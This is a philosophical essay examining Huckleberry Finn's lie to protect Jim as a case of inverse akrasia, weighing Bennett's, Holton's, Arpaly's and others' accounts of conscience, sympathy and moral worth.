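# When Sympathy Overrides Moral Belief: Huckleberry Finn and Inverse Akrasia

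## Huck's lie to the slave hunters and Bennett's account of it

Philosophers use the term "inverse akrasia" for doing the right thing against one's better judgment. The standard example comes from Mark Twain's 1884 novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy from the slave state of Missouri, helps a Black man escape from slavery and comes to believe that he ought to turn him in, but lies to protect him.

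Jonathan Bennett (1974) brought the episode into moral philosophy with *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*. He used it to ask how a person's feelings for other people relate to the principles he has learned, and what happens when those principles are bad. The people around Huck sincerely believe in their principles, as the people around Twain did. Richard Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, quotes Twain's recollection that as a schoolboy he "had no aversion to slavery". Nobody spoke against it in his hearing, and the local preachers taught that God approved of it. Someone who surveyed the stated moral views in such a town (the verdicts and principles people put into words, as distinct from their feelings and conduct) would have found near-agreement that slavery was right, but would have learned nothing about what stopped Huck from turning Jim in.

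### The promise, the lie and the letter

Huck, who narrates the book, has faked his own murder to escape his violent father. He is hiding on an island in the Mississippi when he comes upon Jim, the slave of Miss Watson, who had tried to give Huck some schooling. Jim will not explain why he is there until Huck promises not to tell, which Huck does without knowing the secret. Jim then admits that he ran away because he overheard Miss Watson say she was going to sell him down to New Orleans for eight hundred dollars, though she had always told him she would not. Huck is startled but stands by his promise. He expects people to call him a low-down abolitionist and despise him for keeping quiet, but says "that don't make no difference."

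Huck and Jim travel down the river by raft at night, heading for Cairo, Illinois, where they could take a steamboat up the Ohio to the free states. One night a fog separates them, with Huck in the canoe and Jim on the raft. When Huck finds the raft again, Jim is asleep, worn out from calling for him. Huck tricks him by insisting that he never left and that Jim dreamed the whole thing. Jim half believes it and works out an elaborate meaning for the dream, until Huck points to the leaves and the smashed oar on the raft and asks what those stand for. Jim replies that his heart nearly broke when he thought Huck was lost, and that people who make their friends ashamed are trash. Huck takes fifteen minutes to bring himself to apologise to a slave, but he does it and says he was never sorry for it afterwards.

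The following night Jim is trembling with excitement at being so near to freedom, and Huck begins to tremble too, because he has realized that he is helping Jim get there. His conscience starts to trouble him. Conscience here means the inner voice that rebukes a person by the moral code he has learned, whether that code is good or bad. Huck has learned the code of a slave state, so his conscience rebukes him for silently watching poor Miss Watson's property leave when she never did anything to him. Jim makes things worse by talking aloud about his plans. He will save up and buy his wife, then the two of them will work to buy their two children, and if the children's owner won't sell, they will get an abolitionist to steal them. Huck is appalled, because the children belong to a man who has never done him any harm. He tells his conscience to let up on him, resolves to paddle ashore at the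 first light he sees and turn Jim in, and immediately feels "light as a feather."

At this point Huck believes that he ought to give Jim up. This is an explicit moral belief, meaning one he would state and sincerely assent to if asked.

When a light appears, Huck offers to take the canoe and find out whether the place is Cairo. Jim puts his old coat in the bottom for him to sit on. As Huck pushes off, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had and his only friend now, and then, from fifty yards away, that Huck is the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick but still thinks he has to turn Jim in. Just then two men with guns come along in a skiff, looking for five runaways, and ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them, but "the words wouldn't come." He sees himself weakening, decides he hasn't the spunk of a rabbit,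 gives up trying, and says the man is white.

The men decide to look for themselves. Huck urges them to, saying that the man aboard is his father, who is ill, and that everybody he asks to help tow the raft goes away. Although he could not bring himself to tell the truth a minute earlier, he now lies skilfully. He never names the illness, but the men infer that it is smallpox and back off. They feel mean about leaving him, so they float him two twenty-dollar gold pieces on a board. Huck climbs back on the raft feeling low because he "knowed very well" that he had done wrong. Then he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides that from now on he will do whatever comes handiest. Jim has been hiding in the water under the stern oar with only his nose showing. The lie saves him from capture that night but does not bring him to freedom, because the raft has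 probably already passed Cairo in the fog and the current is carrying it further into slave country.

Much later, and much further south, a swindler who has been travelling with them hands Jim over as a runaway for forty dollars. Huck, alone again, goes through the struggle a second time. He thinks of the shame if people at home learn that he helped a slave get free, and he thinks that Providence has been watching him and that people who act as he has go to everlasting fire. He kneels to pray for reform but cannot, because he knows he does not mean it. So he writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, and feels clean of sin for the first time in his life. But he puts the letter down, goes on thinking, and remembers the trip down the river. Jim stood Huck's watch on top of his own so that Huck could sleep, and was overjoyed when Huck came back out of the fog. Huck says he can find no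 places to "harden" himself against Jim. He picks up the letter, trembling, holds his breath for a minute, and says to himself, "All right, then, I'll go to hell." He tears it up and starts planning how to steal Jim out of slavery again.

### Akrasia, weakness of will and moral worth

Huck blames his lie on weakness, and Bennett calls it weakness of will, a phrase that covers two conditions later writers distinguish. Akrasia is acting against what one judges, all things considered, to be best. Weakness of will, in Holton's sense, is giving up a resolution without good reason, and it can occur without akrasia. For example, a man who has resolved to stop drinking might persuade himself at a party that tonight is an exception. If he then drinks, he is doing what he now judges best, so he is not akratic, but he has still given up his resolution without good reason.

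On Holton's account, Huck is plausibly weak-willed twice. He resolved on the island not to tell, but drops that resolution when his conscience begins to trouble him. Holton allows that this first case is debatable, because pangs of conscience might be a good enough reason to reconsider. Huck then resolves to tell, but drops that resolution too when the men in the skiff question him, though he has learned nothing new about Jim or slavery in between. Whether he is also akratic depends on what he believed when he spoke, which his report of how feeble he felt does not settle.

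The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder introduced the term inverse akrasia in 1999 for akrasia in which the act is right and the judgment it goes against is mistaken. Knowing someone's mind is enough to tell whether he is akratic, but to tell whether the akrasia is inverse, one also has to know what was actually right, which he may not know himself. Holton points out that inverse akrasia is not very exotic, since people can do the right thing akratically out of fear, inattention, or a wish to fit in. For example, a man is inversely akratic if he believes he ought to inform on his neighbour but fails to do so because the police station is a long walk away.

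Many readers admire Huck, but nobody would admire the idle neighbour. The two may differ in moral worth, which is the degree to which someone deserves praise or blame for an act, as distinct from whether the act is right. The neighbour does what is right but deserves no credit, because the harm he would have caused played no part in keeping him at home. The facts that make an act right are called its right-making features. In Huck's case, they include the fact that the lie spares a person from slavery. If Huck deserves credit, as Arpaly holds, it must be because something about Jim's situation moved him.

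This could be true even if Huck never saw his act in that light. Holton uses the term "moral blindsight" for acting for a moral reason without being aware of doing so. He takes the name from patients who can steer around obstacles that they apparently aren't aware of seeing. Moral blindsight is a stronger condition than inverse akrasia, which the idle neighbour has without any moral blindsight. Holton attributes the blindsight reading of Huck to Arpaly and Schroeder, but rejects it.

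### Bennett's argument

Bennett wrote twenty-five years before Arpaly and Schroeder introduced their label, and he used simpler terms. By a bad morality he means one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. He does not claim he can prove that his own is better, and relies on his readers to agree with him about the examples. But he insists that a bad morality is still a morality. The person who holds it sincerely accepts a set of principles, and for him acting well means living up to them. This can be a struggle, because "rotten principles may be as difficult to keep as decent ones." So being conscientious does not keep someone from doing evil, and a person with a bad morality may do less harm when he fails to live up to it.

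Bennett contrasts this with sympathy, by which he means every sort of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness, horror at his pain, or reluctance to do what will bring him misfortune. He distinguishes sympathy sharply from moral judgment. Sympathy for a man in distress may lead someone to help him, and may even lead them to think they ought to, but it is itself a feeling for the man, not a judgment about what to do.

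Feelings and judgments can both move people to act, so they can conflict. Bennett notes that this happens with good moralities too. For example, a sick child clings to its mother and screams when she tries to hand it to the doctor. If she gave way to her sympathy, she would keep hold of the child, and she might well be wrong to. The conflict has the same structure when the morality is bad. The person still sees himself as the mother sees herself, torn between duty and a soft-hearted lapse, but an onlooker who rejects his principles hopes that he lapses.

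Bennett says this happens on the river, where Huck's morality and sympathy are on opposite sides. Someone with decent principles in Huck's place would have had both on the same side, opposed only by greed for the reward or fear of punishment. But nobody taught Huck any principles when he was small, and the only ones he has met since are those of rural Missouri, where owning a slave is considered no different from owning anything else.

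Bennett relies most on the observation that all the reasons in the chapter are on the side of conscience. Huck had never before realized what he was doing; he could have paddled ashore and told somebody; Miss Watson had done nothing to deserve it; the children belonged to a man he didn't even know. Each of these could go into an argument. On Jim's side, Bennett finds only things that happen to Huck. Jim's words take the tuck out of him, he feels sick, he slows down, and when the slave hunters' question comes he cannot speak. Huck never weighs the claims of friendship against the claims of property. Bennett quotes with approval the critic M. J. Sidnell, who considers Huck's concern for Jim irrational throughout, and he praises Twain for capturing so exactly the difference between general principles and "particular unreasoned emotional pulls."

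Bennett's account accurately describes what Huck says to himself on the way to the skiff, but it is less secure as an explanation of what moves him. Jim's last call from the raft is about a promise. Bennett dismisses this as a reason because, he says, promises to slaves "probably don't count" in Huck's morality. But on the island, Huck treats his word to Jim as binding even though he has learned that Jim is a runaway and knows that his neighbours would despise him for it. If Huck still feels somewhat bound by the promise when he is in the canoe, Jim's call reminds him of an obligation, and his sick feeling may come partly from breaking it.

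The scene with the letter, which Bennett does not use, raises a similar doubt. Huck remembers Jim standing watch in his place, and most people would regard such kindness as an excellent reason for loyalty. Bennett could answer that Huck never draws a conclusion from these memories and says only that they would not harden him against Jim. Still, Huck is sitting quietly with the letter in his hand when he chooses, and he knows he is making a choice. This is much less like a failure of nerve than anything he does in the canoe.

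Bennett thinks the episode ends badly in one respect, because he reads Huck's decision to do whatever comes handiest as a decision to give up morality altogether. Huck can reject the code he has learned, but he cannot imagine having a different one. It never occurs to him that slavery is wrong, or that helping Jim is not theft because nobody can own a person. Bennett proposes that people should check their principles against their sympathies, but Huck has no way to formulate that idea.

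### Himmler and Edwards

Bennett compares Huck with two real men to show what else can happen when sympathy meets a bad morality. Huck acts on his sympathy, whereas Bennett thinks Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and, through it, the Nazi concentration camps, felt sympathy but acted on his principles.

Bennett's evidence is largely Himmler's own words. In a 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler said that most of them knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying together, or five hundred, or a thousand, and that to have stuck it out and remained "decent fellows" was a page of glory. Bennett takes remaining decent to mean keeping one's human sympathies while acting against them. He also cites Himmler's later boast that the SS had found a narrow path between becoming heartless and breaking down, and his remark, reported by his physician, Kersten, that the destruction of the Jews would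 be a great burden for him to bear. Kersten attributed Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions to a division running through his whole life. Bennett agrees, and thinks they resulted from Himmler overriding his feelings.

Holton shows that the speech does not support this reading. He quotes an earlier passage from it, drawing on Peter Longerich's 2011 biography of Himmler. Speaking at Posen, Himmler told the generals that they owed honesty, loyalty, comradeship and decency only to people "of our own blood." He said they would treat the others, whom he called human animals, with the sort of decency that Germans show to animals, and that worrying about them would be a crime against their own blood. The decency that Himmler congratulated his men on keeping was thus something they owed to one another. The stomach pains do not support the reading either. Himmler was already discussing them with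 his fiancée in 1928, and Holton infers from her letters that he blamed the strain of constantly disciplining himself to be good. Whatever their cause, the pains began long before the killings.

Bennett could have seen the problem in his own quotations. In one, Himmler says that what happens to a Russian or a Czech does not interest him in the slightest. Holton does not address Himmler's remark to Kersten about the burden, but that remark is second-hand, and a man can find a task burdensome without pitying anyone. Holton concludes that there is no evidence at all that Himmler felt ordinary sympathy for the people he had killed. Given the remark to Kersten, that is perhaps slightly too strong, but it is much closer to the record than Bennett's portrait of a man in torment.

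Bennett's remaining figure is Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American preacher and theologian, whose morality he considers worse than Himmler's, although Edwards tormented nobody. Edwards taught that all human beings deserve hell and that God spares some of them arbitrarily. He argued that eternal torment is fair because a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. He also taught that the saints in heaven will rejoice when they see the damned suffer, and will feel no pity because they will know that it is not fitting. Bennett suggests that Edwards felt no conflict between his morality and his sympathies because those sympathies were weak or missing. He is rightly tentative about this, since sermons on damnation are poor evidence of how a preacher felt about a neighbour in pain.

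If Himmler felt nothing for his victims, he belongs with Edwards, and Bennett has no documented example of a bad morality overcoming a living sympathy. He does mention churchmen who had heretics tortured, and says that some of them must have cared, but he names none. Such an outcome is still possible, and Huck comes close to it. He paddles away from the raft feeling sick and determined to tell on Jim, and if he had found the words more easily when he met the men, principle would have won. But Bennett loses support for his sharp distinction between feeling and judgment, because Himmler was his one worked example from life of a man in whom the two stayed opposed for years. Without Himmler, his evidence is mainly a character in a novel, and Holton doubts that anyone's sympathies and moral beliefs are so clearly separate.

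The corrected account of Himmler also makes Huck look luckier. Bennett describes principle and sympathy as conflicting when someone has to act. Himmler's instructions to his generals and Edwards's remarks about the saints apply at an earlier stage, because they specify who should be pitied. Whether Himmler had lost his sympathy because of his principles or never had any, he had none left to make him hesitate. Huck grew up with a similar rule, under which Jim is property and Miss Watson is the person to feel sorry for. He does feel sorry for her, but he has also shared a raft with Jim, and the rule has not stopped him from caring what happens to Jim.

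Those who hold Huck up as an example are committed to saying that his feeling for Jim was a better guide to what he should do than his belief was, and that this was no accident. Hardly anyone who rejects slavery will deny that he should have lied. The claim that it was no accident needs much more argument, because the idle man who never reached the police station also acted better than he would have by following his beliefs. Bennett says only that Huck will do well without principles because his sympathies are "broad and kind" and the morality he is rejecting is narrow and cruel. This leaves open what in Jim's situation Huck's sympathies were responding to, and whether they would have led him to do the right thing if Jim had been a stranger.

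## What Huck believes at the moment he lies

Huck's lie is a case of inverse akrasia only if he judges, while telling it, that he ought to give Jim up. Bennett and Arpaly both think he does. In a passage of *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Holton quotes, Arpaly adds that Huck does not have the belief that he is doing right "anywhere in his head."

Other philosophers have questioned this. Holton thinks Huck is undecided when the men question him, so he has no judgment to act against and is not akratic. Carol Freedman and Zoë Johnson King think Huck already partly sees that protecting Jim is right. If he still judged on balance that he should tell, he might be akratic, but he would not have moral blindsight, because he would be partly aware of his reason for lying. Craig Taylor and Matilde Liberti think Huck is incapable of betraying Jim, whatever he judges.

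### The published chapter

In the 1884 text, when Huck resolves to tell, he is sure he ought to, and when he climbs back on the raft, he is sure he has done wrong. Little time passes in between, so the simplest assumption is that he believed the same thing throughout.

The main evidence against the view that Huck still believes he should turn Jim in is a remark he makes as he paddles away. After Jim calls him his best friend, Huck says he "warn't right down certain" whether he was glad he had started. Bennett treats this as a change in how Huck feels, and the wording supports him, because someone can regret starting something he still considers his duty. Huck's next thought is that he has got to do it and can't get out of it. Holton takes this to mean that Huck is continuing out of resolve rather than conviction.

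Holton also has to explain why Huck says afterwards that he did wrong. He suggests that Huck may be using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what his conscience calls wrong, just as a teenager can call a word "bad language" without thinking there is anything bad about it. But Huck goes on to blame his failure on not having got started right when he was little. If he only meant that his conscience disapproved, he would have no failure to explain.

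### What Twain added on his reading tour

Holton's best evidence comes from outside the novel. In 1895 Twain began a world tour, reading from his books. His most popular reading was the scene with the slave hunters, which he titled "Small-pox and a lie save Jim." On the voyage to Australia he drafted an introduction to it, proposing that in a moral emergency a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience. He described the chapter as one in which "a sound heart & a deformed conscience come into collision" and conscience loses.

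He also added lines to the scene itself. After Huck says he is not certain whether he is glad he started, the reading copy adds that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." It also adds the line "I just let go and give up" between Huck's feeling sick and his telling himself that he has got to do it. Holton concludes that on Twain's account Huck has stopped trying to work out what he should do, and that when he meets the men he has no judgment about what is best.

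In May 1896, for the South African part of the tour, Twain wrote a speech for Huck to make after the lie. Huck is about to be glad that Jim is safe when his conscience starts on him again. He complains that it would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up, and now it means to keep him awake for a week because he didn't. "You don't know right from wrong," he tells it, and he says it is no use to him.

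The added line about right and wrong is the only place where Huck explicitly doubts his duty. The other additions are less clear. The introduction describes a conflict that fits Bennett's account. "I just let go and give up" could mean that Huck's strength failed him, especially as the next sentence begins with "But." Another added line supports Bennett. When Huck first resolves to turn Jim in, he says in the reading copy that he felt good because "I knowed I was doing right now."

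The South African speech also bears on whether Huck saw his feeling for Jim as a moral matter. Holton thinks Twain saw conscience as a monitor that checks a person's conduct against whatever moral codes he has absorbed, even if they are inconsistent. If Huck would also have had a guilty conscience about betraying Jim, he must already have had some standard by which betraying Jim was wrong, and his feeling for Jim would have been a moral matter even in his own eyes. This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the speech. In the novel, Huck says only that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, which could be ordinary misery at losing a friend, without self-reproach.

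One passage in the novel suggests that Twain already had this view of conscience in 1884. Late in the book, Huck sees a crowd carrying off the two swindlers, tarred and feathered. He pities them and feels somehow to blame, though he has done nothing to them. He concludes that "a person's conscience ain't got no sense" and blames him whether he does right or wrong. No rule about property could have produced this guilt, so Huck's conscience does sometimes respond to his feelings for people. But he says this about the swindlers, not Jim, and many chapters after the lie.

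The tour texts therefore show how Twain understood Huck in 1895 and 1896, but they are weaker evidence about the novel he had published a decade earlier. He was preparing a chapter for people who would hear it once, and he may have been spelling out what he had always meant or improving on it. Holton is unsure whether the South African speech was new or recorded what Twain had been saying on stage earlier in the tour. The novel alone supports Bennett's view somewhat better than Holton's, but in the version Twain performed, Huck is undecided, at least in the canoe.

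The two views are closer than they look, because Huck has two kinds of belief. He believes in general that people should return runaway slaves, and he would have said so if the men in the skiff had asked him. Nobody in this dispute claims that he had dropped this belief. But he may have wavered on whether he should give up Jim there and then. Akrasia depends on this second judgment, and someone can lose confidence in it while still accepting the general rule.

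### How much Huck half-sees

Twain remembered feeling divided himself. When he was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly, and the slave died within the hour. Twain recalled in *Following the Equator* (1897) that he knew the man had a right to kill his slave, "and yet it seemed a pitiful thing and somehow wrong", though he could not have explained why. He wrote that nobody in the village approved, but no one said much about it. This is an old man's memory of his childhood, but it matches what Freedman and Johnson King see in Huck. The young Twain accepted the rule, yet he felt that the act was wrong as well as pitiful.

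Freedman, in *The Morality of Huck Finn* (1997), bases her argument on the later scene in which Huck tears up his letter to Miss Watson. She thinks he reaches "a more heart-felt conception of what's right" there, and so does not do what he believes is wrong. Her evidence is that he thinks mostly about disgrace and hell. Someone can expect a punishment without thinking he deserves it, so Huck's "I'll go to hell" need not mean that he believes he is doing wrong.

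This reading fits the letter scene fairly well, although Huck also reproaches himself there for robbing a poor old woman who never harmed him. It does not fit the earlier canoe scene, where he hardly thinks about punishment and feels guilty for being mean to Miss Watson. Huck could have come to see helping Jim as right by the time he tears up the letter, even if he did not see it that way when he lied.

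Johnson King (2020) argues more generally that a person who has no idea he is doing right does so only by accident. This gives Huck's admirers a motive to find some such idea in him, but it is not evidence that he had one. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) attributes to Huck an implicit commitment to Kant's principle of humanity, the rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means. If the commitment is implicit enough, Huck could have it without even suspecting that he was doing right, and Arpaly would still be correct about what he believes.

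Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, suggests something more specific that Huck might have partly recognized. Contrary to what Bennett assumes, white Missourians disagreed about how owners should treat slaves, and Huck takes sides. Later in the novel he strongly disapproves of a sale that splits up a family. Many white Missourians also thought there was something wrong with selling a slave down the river, where the work was usually harsher. When Jim explains on the island that Miss Watson was going to sell him to New Orleans, Huck knows that Jim has a wife and children near the town. Clarke thinks this is why Huck's conscience doesn't trouble him for the next eight chapters.

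Clarke also doubts Bennett's claim that Huck could not conceive of any other morality. Abolitionists from Illinois, just across the river, often came into Missouri to hand out pamphlets and help enslaved people escape. Huck knows what an abolitionist is, and he has heard his father rage about a Black man from Ohio who was allowed to vote.

If Clarke is right, Huck had a reason against returning Jim that came from the morality of his own town, and he could have accepted it without doubting that slavery was right. But when he needs this reason, on the way to the skiff, he says nothing about New Orleans or about Jim losing his family, and he is appalled when Jim talks of getting his children back. Clarke's explanation is that the sale was no longer on Huck's mind by then. He supposes that Huck had unconsciously concluded that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. This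 is possible, but it is as hard to confirm from the text as any other unconscious belief.

### Whether Huck could have told

Huck says that the words would not come. Taylor and Liberti take this more literally than Bennett does, and treat it as an example of moral incapacity. The term comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished moral incapacities from merely psychological ones. A man who cannot cross a high bridge because he freezes has a psychological incapacity. If he cannot bring himself to cheat his sister, his incapacity is probably moral, because it expresses what he cares about.

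According to Williams, a moral incapacity is one that a person could reach, or could have reached, by deliberating about what to do. Huck's inability does not fit this well, because all his deliberation favours telling. Taylor (2002), in *Moral Incapacity and Huckleberry Finn*, argues that an incapacity can be moral without any deliberation behind it, if it belongs to a larger pattern in how the person responds to others. Huck's pattern could include the promise on the island and the apology after the fog. Someone who was merely tongue-tied in front of armed men would have no such history. In *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012), Taylor adds that many everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on moral beliefs about them.

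On this view, exactly what Huck judged in the skiff matters less than philosophers have supposed. The view also makes it doubtful that Huck was akratic, since people usually call someone akratic only if he could have done what he judged best.

Liberti traces Huck's action to an underlying moral identity. Holton objects that it is easy to imagine Huck doing the opposite, and he is right that the scene feels as if it could go either way. Huck tries to speak up for only a second or two before giving up, which is not long enough to show that he could not have done it. He later manages to write the letter to Miss Watson, though he does not send it. The view that Huck is incapable of betraying Jim also explains his silence better than it explains the lies that follow. Nothing prevents him from speaking when he tells the men that the man on the raft is white, or when he leads them to suspect smallpox.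 If he cannot betray Jim, he may have to lie, because saying nothing would give Jim away. But lying is something he does, and does well, and one can still ask what he thinks of it.

### The closing chapters

Philosophers usually stop at the lie or the letter, but the novel goes on for another dozen chapters. Literary scholars call most of this last part "the evasion," Tom Sawyer's word for a stylish escape. Jim is locked in a cabin on a plantation owned by Tom's relatives, and Huck asks Tom to help get him out. Freeing Jim would be easy, but Tom wants an escape like those in the romantic novels he has read.

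For three weeks the boys put Jim through Tom's version of imprisonment. They fill his cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and the rats bite him repeatedly. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, and he nearly smashes his teeth on it. Tom considers sawing off one of Jim's legs, and would like to keep the game going for eighty years. Tom's anonymous warnings bring out fifteen armed farmers, one of whom shoots Tom in the leg as the three escape. Jim stays with Tom until a doctor comes, and is recaptured as a result. Tom then reveals that Jim was free all along, because Miss Watson had died two months earlier and freed him in her will.

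Clarke charges that Huck goes along with all this without any sign of moral discomfort. Huck objects to Tom's more elaborate plans on practical grounds, but when Jim bites on the brass, Huck comments that nothing could have worked better. When Huck learns that Tom knew Jim was free, he is only relieved to understand why such a well-brought-up boy would help a slave escape. As Holton reports, Kristina Gehrman (2018) also considers Huck a deeply flawed character, and she and Clarke both rely heavily on these chapters.

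These chapters are strong evidence against the view that Huck worked out the truth about slavery on the river. He never says that slavery is wrong. When Jim gives up his chance of escape to stay with Tom, Huck concludes that Jim "was white inside." Clarke takes this to mean that Huck has made an exception for Jim without changing his view of other Black people. The chapters also undermine Taylor's reading, which depends on a pattern throughout Huck's life. Even so, Huck never hands Jim over or stops trying to free him. He might treat Jim cruelly for the sake of a game and still be incapable of betraying him.

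It is less clear what the chapters show about the moment of the lie. Holton does not know what to make of them, thinks Twain abandons any careful account of Huck's psychology in them, and follows Hemingway's advice to stop reading before them. Ignoring the chapters is convenient for Holton, but Clarke has a difficulty too. He favours an interpretation, common among literary scholars, on which the evasion is an allegory of the two decades after the Civil War. On this reading, Tom keeping a legally free man locked up represents the Southern states using laws to keep Black people unequal after slavery had ended. If Twain shaped Huck's behaviour in these chapters to represent well-meaning whites of the 1870s, it is poor evidence of what Huck believed when he lied.

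In a 1966 book quoted in a *Virginia Quarterly Review* essay, the critic James Cox argues that by choosing hell, Huck gives up the world of pleasure for a moral choice and so commits himself to playing Tom Sawyer's role. On this reading, Huck has changed by the end of the story, so readers should be careful about inferring his earlier state of mind from his later actions.

### Neoptolemus and Schindler

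Arpaly and Schroeder gave two other examples of inverse akrasia, and Holton rejects both. One is Neoptolemus, the young son of Achilles in Sophocles' *Philoctetes*. The Greeks need Philoctetes' bow to win the Trojan War, and Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to get it by deceit. Neoptolemus agrees very reluctantly, lies, and obtains the bow. Then he is ashamed, confesses, and eventually gives it back. Arpaly and Schroeder think that when he confesses, he does the right thing while believing it is wrong.

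Neoptolemus clearly does not have moral blindsight. When he agrees to the plan, he says that he will set aside his sense that it is wrong, so he knows from the start what is wrong with it. It is harder to say whether he is akratic. Holton follows Aristotle in describing him as abandoning the belief that he should lie, in which case he is not acting against his judgment. This fits the return of the bow better than it fits the confession. After telling the truth, Neoptolemus refuses to give the bow back, saying that justice and expediency oblige him to obey his commanders. He may therefore still believe, when he confesses, that he should complete the mission, which the confession endangers. If so, Arpaly and Schroeder have a brief case of inverse akrasia, though one in which he sees why he is acting.

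Oskar Schindler, a German factory owner who saved Jews in occupied Poland by employing them, would be a more important example because he was a real person. Arpaly and Schroeder describe him as Steven Spielberg's film *Schindler's List* portrays him, a self-declared egoist who regards his increasingly expensive rescues as weakness or makes excuses for them afterwards. Holton did not get this impression from the film. He also consults the book it was based on, which Thomas Keneally wrote from interviews with many of those involved with the factory. Keneally writes that Schindler felt "a fundamental disgust" when he saw the SS clear the Jewish quarter of Kazimierz in December 1939, before he had bought the factory. Holton concludes that Schindler always saw his rescues as morally required.

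The evidence can't establish that much. The people Schindler employed could describe what he did better than what he told himself, and he could have been disgusted by the SS without judging what he ought to do. But those who offer him as an example have to show that he thought he was acting wrongly, and a film character's cynical remarks don't show this. Arpaly and Schroeder can still use the film character, but only as another fictional case.

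### Whether an imagined case is enough

Arpaly replied in 2015 that her argument did not depend on whether she had understood Twain correctly. Julia Markovits had made the same point in 2010, arguing that what matters is that someone who acts rightly while really believing he is acting wrongly is "psychologically imaginable."

Holton answers by distinguishing three uses of fiction. A story can give a vivid example of something already known to exist. It can support a claim that something is possible, as when philosophers imagine zombies that are physically like people but have no consciousness. It can also test reactions, whether or not the case is possible. Holton thinks the interesting question in moral psychology is how people behave given how they are actually made, so a fictional example has to resemble real cases. Bare possibility is of little interest to Holton here, because people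 could have been made in all sorts of ways.

Arpaly and Markovits are right that misreading a novel does not refute a theory of moral worth. A fictional character can illustrate the theory that a person deserves credit when the features that make an act right move him to do it, whatever he believes about the act, but cannot show that any real person is like this. Holton's doubts are only about moral blindsight. He does not think it impossible, but he gives two reasons to expect it to be rare.

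People like to think well of themselves, so someone moved by a good reason will usually be keen to notice it, and Holton sees no reason why Huck should want to make himself look worse. But Huck may not need a motive to do so. He has grown up hearing that he is bad, so an unflattering explanation of his behaviour comes easily to him. The flattering one would make him an abolitionist, which nobody he knows would admire.

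Holton's other reason is that sympathy affects moral belief much as sight affects belief about the world. Feeling for someone normally pushes us at once towards thinking that we should not hurt him. The push can fail to produce that belief, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. This comparison counts against moral blindsight, because the person who has measured the lines still knows how they look. But it also shows how Huck could firmly believe that he should turn Jim in while doing so still seemed wrong to him. He would then be akratic after all, which Holton denies.

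Arpaly and Schroeder also rely on readers' reactions, which raises a further difficulty. They point out that readers see the lie as the act of a boy with his heart in the right place. But readers form that opinion after many chapters with Huck and Jim, and perhaps partly because they think Huck has some inkling that he is right. A philosopher who stipulates that he has no such inkling has changed the case, and she can't assume that readers would admire this Huck as much without describing him to people and asking them.

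## What his sympathy is a response to

Whatever Huck believed in the canoe, he was reluctant to give Jim up. If he was responding to facts about Jim that count against betraying him, his feeling reflected facts that his explicit moral beliefs left out.

People can respond correctly to things about which they have false beliefs. Holton gives the example of steering a bicycle. Most cyclists think they turn the handlebars the way they want to go, but if they did only that, the bicycle would skid. To go left, they first turn the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes them lean left. Children learn to do this without realizing it, and cyclists who explain steering wrongly still steer well. Holton doubts that Huck is much like them, because the first turn happens too fast to notice and Huck certainly notices his reluctance. Still, the example shows that experience can train a response without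 correcting a false belief about it.

*Moral Experience* describes moral empiricism, the view that experience of particular situations can teach people moral truths they could not have reached by reasoning alone. If Huck learned a moral truth this way, facts about Jim must have shaped his sympathy. Bennett, Arpaly and Chad Kleist give different accounts of what those facts were.

### An unreasoned pull

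Bennett calls Huck's sympathy an "unargued, natural feeling for his friend," which rules out argument as its source but leaves mostly open what it responds to. In his general examples, sympathy responds to something, such as a person's pain or loneliness, so he need not think that Huck's is blind. But he places all the reasons on the side of conscience and only emotional pulls on the side of sympathy.

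Jenny Teichman's reply to Bennett, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), takes his view to be that a triumph of sympathy over morality may be a good thing, but is also a triumph of irrationality over reason. Sympathy's triumph is irrational only if a feeling that nobody has argued for has no reason behind it. Someone who recoils from the smell of rotten meat has not argued for anything, but the rot is a reason to recoil. In the same way, Huck may feel sick because Jim trusts him, even if he never thinks of Jim's trust as a reason. Bennett's observation about the chapter concerns only the reasons that Huck puts into words.

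*Moral Delusion* (1981), another reply to Bennett, contrasts his account with the critic Peter Coveney's. Coveney describes Huck as torn between two moralities, one repressive and the other "the spontaneous morality of the heart." This assumes too much in the opposite direction from Bennett, because Huck's feeling deserves to be called a morality only if it responds to something that matters morally.

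### Jim as someone like himself

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly thinks it does. She first describes a version of Huck whose reluctance comes from an "atavistic" mechanism, like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes and other infantile features. She says this Huck would not be acting for reasons at all. She attributes this reading to Bennett, which is a little unfair, since Bennett describes a feeling for a friend.

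On the reading Arpaly favours, Huck's gut reactions are more egalitarian than his opinions. He is the reverse of someone with liberal views who crosses the road when a person of another race approaches. While travelling with Jim, Huck keeps noticing, without reflecting on it, that Jim talks as he does and has roughly the same knowledge, ignorance and superstitions. He comes to see Jim as a full person like himself and increasingly treats him as a friend. Arpaly thinks Huck is reluctant to turn Jim in largely because he sees Jim this way, though he never becomes aware that he does.

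Her main evidence is the apology after the fog, which she considers unthinkable in a society that treats Black men as subhuman. The *Virginia Quarterly Review* essay places Huck's discovery of Jim's humanity in a series of episodes that begins with an earlier trick. On the island, Huck coils a dead rattlesnake on Jim's blanket. Its mate comes and bites Jim, who is ill for four days, and Huck throws both snakes into the bushes so that Jim won't find out whose fault it was. After the fog, Huck makes a fool of Jim again, but this time he admits it and apologises. Huck may have changed between the two tricks. The apology could also be partly the effect of a rebuke, since Jim tells Huck to his face what he thinks of him after the fog, whereas he never learned the truth about the snake.

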